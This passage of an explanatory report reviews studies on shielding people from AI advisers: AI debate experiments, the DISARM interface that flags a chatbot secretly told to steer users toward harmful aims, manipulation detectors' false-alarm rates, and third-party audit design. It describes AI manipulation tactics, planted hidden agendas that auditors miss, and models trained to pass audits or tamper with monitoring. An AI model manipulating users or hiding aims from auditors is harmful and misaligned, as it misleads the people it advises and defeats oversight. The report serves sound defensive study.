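Judges' final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with a single adviser. The gap was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs, but about half of it arose because the single adviser made them less accurate. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

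Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% confident would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy with a single adviser, which is worse than if they had always claimed 50%.

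But an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor stand-in for a leading chatbot. The published counts allow a fairer comparison. When the single adviser argued for the truth, 84% of judges finished with the right answer, and when it argued for a falsehood, 37% did. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right on a fraction *q* of questions, their accuracy would be roughly

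37% + 47% × q

This equals debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would reach about 79%, nine points more than with debate. The experiment therefore supports using debate to protect against an unreliable adviser, but not to replace a reliable one. A user who can't tell which kind she has might still accept lower average accuracy for that protection.

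In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in five experiments with a total of 507 people, using scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

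Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and then judged the same question alone. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The percentages imply that the groups had 92 and 80 people.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it overstates what people learned. This group started below 50%, so random guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points on average. If 92 people only guessed, their score would be at least as far from 50% as 57.6% is about one time in six. Combining this group with two others that also read debates and answered before discussing them gives better evidence. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is too far above 50% for guessing to be a plausible explanation. Debate therefore helped people find the truth,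 but a gain of about ten points is a more realistic estimate than 16.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% beforehand to 58.4%. They take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Combining several people's answers gave the highest accuracy. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These figures come from regrouping answers from the other experiments, not from a separate trial. They imply 72 groups, so weighting produced only two more correct decisions than a simple majority did. Discussing the debate did not help the human groups, whose accuracy was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward.

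Someone deciding alone can pay attention to how sure she feels. Among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% overall. Only about 28% of people were that confident.

### When an AI does the judging

Results were mixed when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three.

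Discussion among copies of one model could spread mistakes. In panels of three, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy further. Panels of different models did better, but those judges had also been given different personas, so the variety of models may not be the reason.

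These findings matter for products such as Perplexity's, where one model acts as an AI judge and resolves conflicts between other models' answers. A user who reads only the merged answer depends on that model's judgement. Microsoft's version lets users read both original reports, which is safer if they have time.

Earlier debate experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, also had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer directly. Election advice can resemble the first case, because an AI can look up a candidate's record and quote it to a voter who has never read it. Relationship advice is closer to the reverse, because the user has lived with her partner and the debaters know only what she tells them.

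### Questions without a right answer

In both experiments with human judges, every claim had a known answer and the researchers made one debater argue for it. How to vote or whether to separate depends partly on facts, but also on values. A voter who knows what each candidate would do about energy bills and schools still has to decide which matters more to her. Nobody can score that decision as correct, so a rise in accuracy on COVID-19 claims can't show that debate would improve it.

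Some evidence suggests that advice changes such choices less than it changes factual beliefs. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. In the Oxford fundraising experiment, however, an AI instructed to persuade people did raise donations. A second adviser may therefore have little to correct unless the first one is trying to persuade.

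In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how debate works without a right answer, using moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked four models each question repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another in front of an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

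In some debates, models that could choose their side after reading a description of a judge likely to reject their usual answer tended to choose the side the judge would favour. A voter who tells two chatbots her politics and then lets them pick sides could therefore hear two versions of what she already thinks. Giving each AI a fixed side prevents this, but it makes one of them argue for something it would not otherwise recommend.

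The debates also favoured whichever model spoke second in each round, because it could answer its opponent's latest argument and had the last word. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage, and Carro and colleagues used that format in their 2026 experiments.

A harder problem is that the more persuasive side may win, whatever the merits of its case. Defenders of debate reply that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so the truthful side should have an advantage. The human experiments partly support them. If only skill mattered, two copies of the same model would be evenly matched and judges would be right about 50% of the time, but they were right 58.6% of the time in one experiment and 70.1% in the other. That advantage depends on one side arguing for something false, so it disappears when, for example, both candidates' records are accurate and the disagreement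 is about priorities.

In the 2025 study, the models were more persuasive when they argued for their usual answer than when they argued against it. Yet GPT-5 rated their arguments against it as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The winning side therefore did not always have the better arguments, at least by another AI's ratings. If the same holds for politics, and most leading models lean the same way on an issue, a debate between them could pass on that bias while appearing balanced.

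This is a reason for caution more than a demonstrated effect. The judge may have shared the debaters' usual answers, or those answers may have been easier to defend. No human judged these debates, and people may be harder or easier to sway than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers could test the objection on undecided voters even without a correct answer. They could have two models debate the candidates for governor, then swap which model argues for which candidate and which speaks last, and show each version to a different group. If the groups favoured different candidates, the format or the debaters' skill would be influencing their choices. They could also ask voters to rank their priorities beforehand and check whether their choices fitted those priorities better after a debate than after a single answer.

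Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports using debate mainly for the factual parts of a decision. Two AIs could usefully argue over whether a candidate's plan would lower energy bills, or whether moving out would end someone's liability for a joint loan. If they argued over whether a woman should forgive her partner, both would be relying on her account of the relationship, and she couldn't tell whether the winning AI had the better case or was just better at debating.

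## Do warnings during a conversation protect people?

A monitor that warns users about manipulative replies gives them less to read than a debate does. But it gives them no counter-argument, so it helps only if the warning is right and they know what to do with it. People who can spot bad advice themselves have little need for a monitor.

### What people notice without help

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time or always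 wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The last three columns of the table show the share who switched, broken down by the AI's record in the first four conversations.

| Experiment | Saw correct answers? | AI always right | AI right half the time | AI always wrong |
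|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Among people who never saw the correct answers, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. The third experiment is more worrying because its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Nearly half of those who had dealt with the always-wrong AI and received no feedback gave up that correct answer.

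In the second experiment, these participants rated the always-wrong AI as making mistakes more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They also resisted false arguments more than true ones in the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about. But their suspicions did not make them more careful with the fifth question.

People were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers had told the always-wrong AI to mislead participants, but those who had seen it fail repeatedly rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

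The instructions had already warned participants that "The advisor may not always be correct" and told them to think critically. Every group saw this notice, so the experiments can't show whether it helped, but it was clearly not enough to make people distinguish a reliable adviser from an unreliable one. Most participants were students answering science and logic puzzles, who may have cared less about the outcome than someone making a personal decision. But a person who asks how to vote or whether to leave a partner rarely gets prompt feedback on the advice, much like the groups who never saw the correct answers.

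### An interface that names the tactics

A monitor could supply some of the missing feedback. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation.

The researchers tested DISARM on 488 Americans, who first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each person then chose one of the topics where their ratings and confidence were lowest, and sent a chatbot seven to ten messages about it. The researchers had told this chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a hidden, harmful aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but 238 people used DISARM and 250 had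 an ordinary chat window.

DISARM's first notice appears after the chatbot's third reply. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and labels the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. After a short tutorial, the user can continue chatting, and a small tag marks each reply that contains a tactic. Clicking on a reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may influence the reader and describes the hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counts the flagged replies and lists the tactics. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried that version found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

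| Measure | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in own rating (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Chatbot had good intentions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Chatbot was ethical (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Plans to act on some of the advice (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| The same, after learning of the hidden aim (1–7) | 3.6 | 2.8 |

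DISARM reduced the belief shift by 12 points, or 78%. The point difference is easier to interpret than the percentage because participants chose from topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them again, even without persuasion. This would have raised both groups' figures by about the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged but making the percentage less exact. The true gap is probably between 8 and 16 points, and the researchers found no sign that it differed between topics.

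The warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more than their intention to act on its advice. Ratings of its ethics fell by 1.8 points, while intention to act fell by one point, to an average of 3.2. That average suggests that some people who had seen the warnings were still prepared to follow the advice.

A warning during the conversation may protect people more than being told the full truth afterwards. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim. People without DISARM then became less willing to act on the advice, but their average rating of 3.6 was still above the 3.2 that DISARM users had given before they were told. This may be partly because people were reluctant to move far from an answer they had just given.

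DISARM users rarely challenged the chatbot's intentions. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 4.6% did so, 28.4% disputed the substance of the advice and 40.5% showed no resistance. The count seems to include messages sent before the first warning, so it probably understates how much users resisted after being warned. Users who went along with the chatbot more often also shifted more towards its aim. This doesn't show that pushing back protects people, because those who were already harder to persuade may have pushed back more.

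Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. Belief that they are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.0 to 4.5 without DISARM and from 4.8 to 4.3 with it. Of the four measures of general trust, only belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell clearly further among DISARM users, from 4.6 to 4.2, while it hardly changed in the other group. The researchers took these ratings after revealing the manipulation to everyone, so most of the lost trust seems to come from having met a manipulative chatbot, whether or not the interface exposed the manipulation.

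### The interface had the manipulator's plan

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan with at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The interface showed the user the plan's contents, so DISARM did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to test the effect of disclosure separately from a detector's accuracy. An independent monitor would normally see only the conversation.

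The researchers also tried detecting the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently, and an LLM classifier labelled replies for comparison. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.352 to 0.486 depending on the label. The classifier's kappas with them were between 0.010 and 0.106. If everyone flagged half of the replies, any two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance. The two people would then agree on 68–74% of replies, and the classifier would agree with them on 51–55%.

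This was a small pilot, and a purpose-built detector could do better. But developers usually train and test detectors on human labels, so if two researchers who know the tactics well often disagree about whether a reply contains one, a detector has no settled answer to learn. Akbulut and colleagues' LLM judge had similar trouble with borderline cases.

If a company's model writes out plans, the company could let a monitor read them. That would help against manipulation the company hadn't intended, but a company that had planted an agenda could keep it out of the plans. An outsider would find the hidden aim especially hard to identify, since auditors often fail to find a planted aim even when they can question a model for hours. Smith and colleagues tested DISARM's notice, tags, explanations and summary only as a package, so it is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on naming the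 aim.

The experiment also couldn't show whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more suspicious of whatever chatbot they were using. It measured only how far beliefs moved, and every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so nobody saw a warning about an honest one.

### Warnings that need no detector

A company or public body could avoid the detection problem by warning everyone before they start. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, tested a short notice of this kind. The notice explained that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

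In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either factual or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants in the second study also saw a specific warning that told them which side the AI would take.

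Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Without a warning, the change was small, about eight points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by about two points.

Telling people which side the AI would take added little protection. In the second study, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If this holds elsewhere, an outside monitor could give useful warnings without identifying the adviser's agenda, which would be its hardest task.

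The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, and the data make a fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. But Orchinik and Rand left it to future work to test whether the warnings also made people less willing to accept accurate advice. Someone can report the same general trust in AI and still dismiss a correct answer that contradicts her. The AI in these studies mostly argued against people's existing views, on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. If warned people changed their views less, the warning may have protected them from a one-sided case or made them more stubborn.

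The closest evidence on accurate advice comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In its first study, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI gave them reasons and evidence against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Presenting the exchange as a debate didn't detectably weaken the effect either.

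The AI was less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use facts or reasoned arguments. It relied more on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

### Why the results can all be true

These studies seem to disagree about whether a warning removes most of an AI's influence, half of it or almost none. Part of the disagreement may be statistical, because the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points between versions. If announcing the AI's intent had reduced its effect by 37%, the low end of Orchinik and Rand's range, the loss would have been about four points, which the study could easily have missed. A loss of more than half is unlikely, though, because the researchers put the probability that the version announcing the AI's intent kept at least half of the standard effect at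 97% or higher.

Whether a warning helps probably also depends on the kind of argument. Suppose that ten facts bear on the choice between two candidates for governor, and that five favour each. An adviser that picked five facts at random would have only a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five that favour the challenger. A voter who hears those five and assumes the adviser is balanced would reasonably conclude that most of the evidence favours the challenger. If she learns that someone told the adviser to argue for the challenger, she can infer nothing from the five facts about the overall balance, so she should change her mind less, even though all five are true.

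A reply to a specific claim depends less on the adviser's motives. Someone might believe the moon landings were faked, for example, because the flag seemed to wave. In the conspiracy study, the AI replied that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out. They can check this explanation and judge whether it answers their doubt, even if they know the AI is meant to change their mind.

Warnings can still reduce the influence of some factual arguments. Orchinik and Rand tested both factual and emotional appeals and found no significant variation in the effect of their warnings across topics and studies. The effect more likely depends on whether the facts settle a particular point or were selected to represent a wider debate. DISARM's warnings could also point to flattery or pressure in the reply, and neither gives a reader reason to accept the advice once she recognises it. The chatbot's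 influence may have fallen further for that reason, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The notices also differed. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong, while Orchinik and Rand told them that it might have a motive. More importantly, Jones and colleagues measured whether people could distinguish a reliable adviser from an unreliable one, whereas Orchinik and Rand measured how far people moved on average. A warning could halve the influence of an AI's good and bad advice alike and still leave people unable to tell them apart.

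### How often a warning would be wrong

A monitor that flags individual replies could warn users without making them doubt every reply, but only if most of its flags were right. That depends on both how accurate the monitor is and how common manipulation is.

Suppose that 1% of an adviser's replies are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented and chosen to favor the detector. On a test set where half the replies were manipulative, this detector would have a kappa of 0.85, far above any score Smith and colleagues' classifier achieved.

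Out of 10,000 replies, 100 would be manipulative, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 honest replies, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags would be correct:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The same detector would look much better or worse if manipulation were more or less common.

| Manipulative replies | Correct flags per 10,000 replies | False flags per 10,000 replies | Share of flags that are right |
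|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Testing the detector only on conversations full of manipulation, like those in the DISARM experiment, would mislead a developer about how well it would perform with an ordinary adviser. If only 1% of replies were manipulative, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of honest replies to 0.9% for half of its flags to be right.

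A flag that is right 15% of the time is still informative, since it raises the chance that a reply is manipulative from 1% to 15%. The absence of a flag lowers that chance to about 0.1%. The flag should be worded as a possibility, such as "This reply could be manipulative", because a flag that presented a tactic as fact would be wrong in most cases.

False alarms also build up over a conversation. If the detector's errors are independent, an honest adviser that gives ten replies has a 40% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. Someone who had one such conversation a day would see a false warning on about 12 days a month. She might start to ignore the warnings, as people often do with repeated ones, or stop trusting an honest adviser.

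The monitor could reduce this problem by warning the user only after three flags. An honest conversation of ten replies would reach three flags only about 1% of the time, while a manipulative one that used a tactic in half of its replies would do so 99% of the time. If 1% of conversations were manipulative in this way, about 47% of the warnings would be right. But the warning would come only after several manipulative replies, and a single well-placed falsehood would never trigger it. These figures also assume that the detector's errors are independent, which may not be true. An honest adviser talking to someone with a violent partner might mention danger in every reply, and the detector could mistake each mention for an appeal to fear.

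Whether a warning is worth showing also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a flag reduces a reply's influence by the same share whether the reply is manipulative or honest. At the 1% rate, there are 495 false flags for every 90 correct ones, so flagging individual replies does more good than harm only if the average manipulative reply does at least 5.5 times as much damage as the average honest reply does good. For a warning that reduces the influence of every reply, the threshold is 99 times. Even a mediocre detector could therefore be much better than distrusting every reply. However, nobody has measured how much influence an honest reply loses when a monitor wrongly flags it, and the loss could be smaller if people can see that the reply's evidence is sound.

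An adviser that talks someone into a ruinous investment could easily do 5.5 times as much harm as an ordinary good answer does good. False warnings matter more when a voter asks for the registration deadline, because a warning on the correct date could keep her from voting. For a question like that, the monitor would protect her better by looking up the date than by judging the tone of the reply.

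## Who commissions audits, who pays, and what may auditors see?

A user can open a second chatbot or switch on a monitor herself, but an audit needs someone to commission it and arrange funding and access to the adviser. The commissioner also tends to choose the questions, so the audit may miss faults that don't interest them.

### Who might commission an audit

The table compares the main candidates. The third column describes what each one's position could tempt it to overlook, not proven misconduct.

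| Commissioner | Usual access | What it might overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Whatever it agrees to show | Faults that would delay a launch | Anthropic's request for an outside review of a safety report |
| Regulator | The public app, plus any records it can legally demand | Faults outside its remit | The Dutch data protection authority's election tests |
| Legislature | Whatever the law makes companies show | Everyday harms that attract less attention than disasters | Illinois's audit law |
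| Public purchaser | Whatever bidders disclose | Faults that affect citizens but not its own staff | A US executive order on buying neutral models |
| Insurer | Whatever applicants disclose | Harms that never lead to a claim | Still mainly a proposal |
| Newspaper | The public app or the API | Reassuring results that make dull stories | The Washington Post's test of six models |
| University | The app, the API and volunteers' accounts | Findings that could cost it funding or data | Princeton's study of ChatGPT's memory |
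| Campaign group | The public app | Results that don't help its cause | Liberties' audit in Hungary |

The commissioners with the best access tend to have the least independence. A newspaper can ask ChatGPT anything and print the answers, but it can't read the instructions that OpenAI gives the model. Evaluators who work with a company can see more, but they may lose access to the next model if they publish something embarrassing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies take part voluntarily and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

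Even so, the public can learn things from such reviews that outsiders couldn't find out. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR has also read the unredacted version of a safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 told US federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It let suppliers show neutrality by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions, so it didn't require an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence.

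Brundage and colleagues also see promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Insurers would have good reason to audit an adviser that might talk customers into ruinous investments, because those customers might sue. But they would have no reason to pay for an audit of voting advice, because a voter whose chatbot never mentioned the candidate who suited her best would have no obvious claim to bring. So far, some insurers have excluded harm caused by AI from their policies.

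Erikson would prefer a politically independent communications agency to oversee audits of voting advice, but notes that countries such as Canada lack a suitable one. Until they have one, she suggests that governments or the chatbot companies give universities and civil society groups money and data. This would improve outsiders' access, but a university that relied on OpenAI for both would be in much the same position as METR.

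### When the audited company pays

In many industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that banning payments that depend on the result isn't enough.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor.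 The market price of an audit often didn't cover the cost of measuring the pollution, which suggests that auditors hadn't taken some of the readings they reported.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, switched to a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
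- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The chance of a re-check was 20%.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, as measured by the re-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors' readings had also been too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the new system reduced this error by 50–70%.

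Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the new system rather than from better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

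Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The conflict of interest also exists outside Gujarat. They cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

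### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that qualifications and professional rules may not keep auditors honest if the company they audit can replace them, though the remedies for this problem are harder to apply to AI.

Random assignment needs a pool of capable auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. A regulator could still choose at random among the qualified organisations, but it would repeatedly select the same few.

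The regulator would also have to re-check a larger share of audits. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a re-check, a team that cheated at all 15 had a 96% chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁵). An auditor who examined only two AI companies a year would have a 36% chance. To raise that to 96%, the regulator would have to re-check about four audits in five. The second team would need to work at almost the same time as the first, because a chatbot can change within weeks.

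Pollution is also easier to check than advice. Gujarat's plants had a legal limit, and a second team could measure the same chemical in the same place, whereas two honest auditors might disagree about whether an AI's answer is slanted. If their pay depended on agreeing, each might learn to give the verdict they expected the other to give.

Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them. Few laws punish a company for slanted advice, so an honest audit would have to work mainly through bad publicity and lost customers.

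Central payment may be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding audits through insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend one over the others because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Illinois will charge large AI developers fees to cover the cost of running its audit law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A 0.2% levy on a company's annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in that law, would raise $1 million. On Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that could pay for an audit lasting several months.

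### Four levels of assurance

More than 40 researchers from universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of these organisations would gain business if audits became routine. The proposal is still useful because it explains what each kind of audit can miss. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best. The costs in the table are loose estimates, and the last column gives the researchers' view in January 2026.

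| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus some private documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to internals, samples of training data, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
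| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models, training data and safety-related internal messages | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Constant checks by several independent teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

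Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The black-box election audits described earlier wouldn't reach even AAL-1, because the auditors saw no private information. Such audits could still find large faults for a fraction of the price, and Brundage and colleagues accept that they are easier to run on a large scale.

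AAL-2 would suit many of the faults those audits found, because they looked accidental. An auditor could read samples of the training data to see how much the model had learned about local parties, or rerun the company's bias tests to see whether the company had published only the flattering results. The auditor could also check that the model examined was the one the public uses.

For now, a company that passes an audit has shown that it takes reasonable care, but it could still be hiding an agenda that it planted in its chatbot. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, auditors gather their own evidence but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption would be wrong if the company had secretly trained its chatbot to favour one party. AAL-3 is the lowest level meant to catch most deliberate concealment, and in January 2026 Brundage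 and colleagues considered it very difficult at best.

At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would also no longer let the company pay for the audit. At AAL-2, they would rely on caps on the share of an auditor's income from any one client, waiting periods before people move between auditor and company, and published contract terms. Gujarat had comparable rules on paper, but they were not enough.

### Access and monitoring

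Brundage and colleagues treat black-box access as the minimum. For firmer conclusions, they would also give auditors access to the model's internals, versions without safeguards, incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. More access doesn't always help an auditor find a hidden aim, as the tests on planted agendas showed. But auditors can establish some facts from records that they can't from a chatbot's answers, such as whether a sponsor paid for a recommendation.

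Companies have good reasons to restrict this access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or users' private data, or let someone steal the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that the public doesn't use.

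Auditors also need to keep companies from watching the tests, because a company that could see them might train its model to pass. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because looking at a single product can mislead. For instance, an auditor who tested only the paid version of a chatbot would miss adverts that appeared only in the free version.

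Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year to keep an audit up to date. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would constantly monitor the model's behaviour and settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and the auditor would downgrade or suspend it if those conditions changed.

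For voting advice, those conditions could include the chatbot's sources, so a review could have been triggered when ChatGPT dropped Democracy Works after the midterms. But the industry has not agreed on how big a change should trigger a review. Auditors could not keep up if they had to review every small edit, but they would miss changes like this one if they reviewed only new models.

### Slant is not on the list

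Unless auditors examine the advice an AI gives, these arrangements don't protect the people who take it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI or encouragement of self-harm.

This list partly covers manipulation. Large-scale disinformation counts as misuse, and the suggested tests for AAL-1 include a model's ability to manipulate. An adviser that made lonely users dependent on it would fall under emergent social phenomena, and so might the worst cases of flattery.

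Political slant fits these categories less well. An accidental slant is unintended behaviour, but that category is for failures that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, so an auditor would have to argue that a slight tilt across millions of conversations qualifies. A slant that the owner wants is intended, and it counts as misuse only if the auditor calls the owner a malicious actor.

Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. They report that the list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI or didn't cause very significant harm. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because people can't report a slant they never notice.

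### Which laws reach political or personal advice

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must check whether the company has written, published and followed a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

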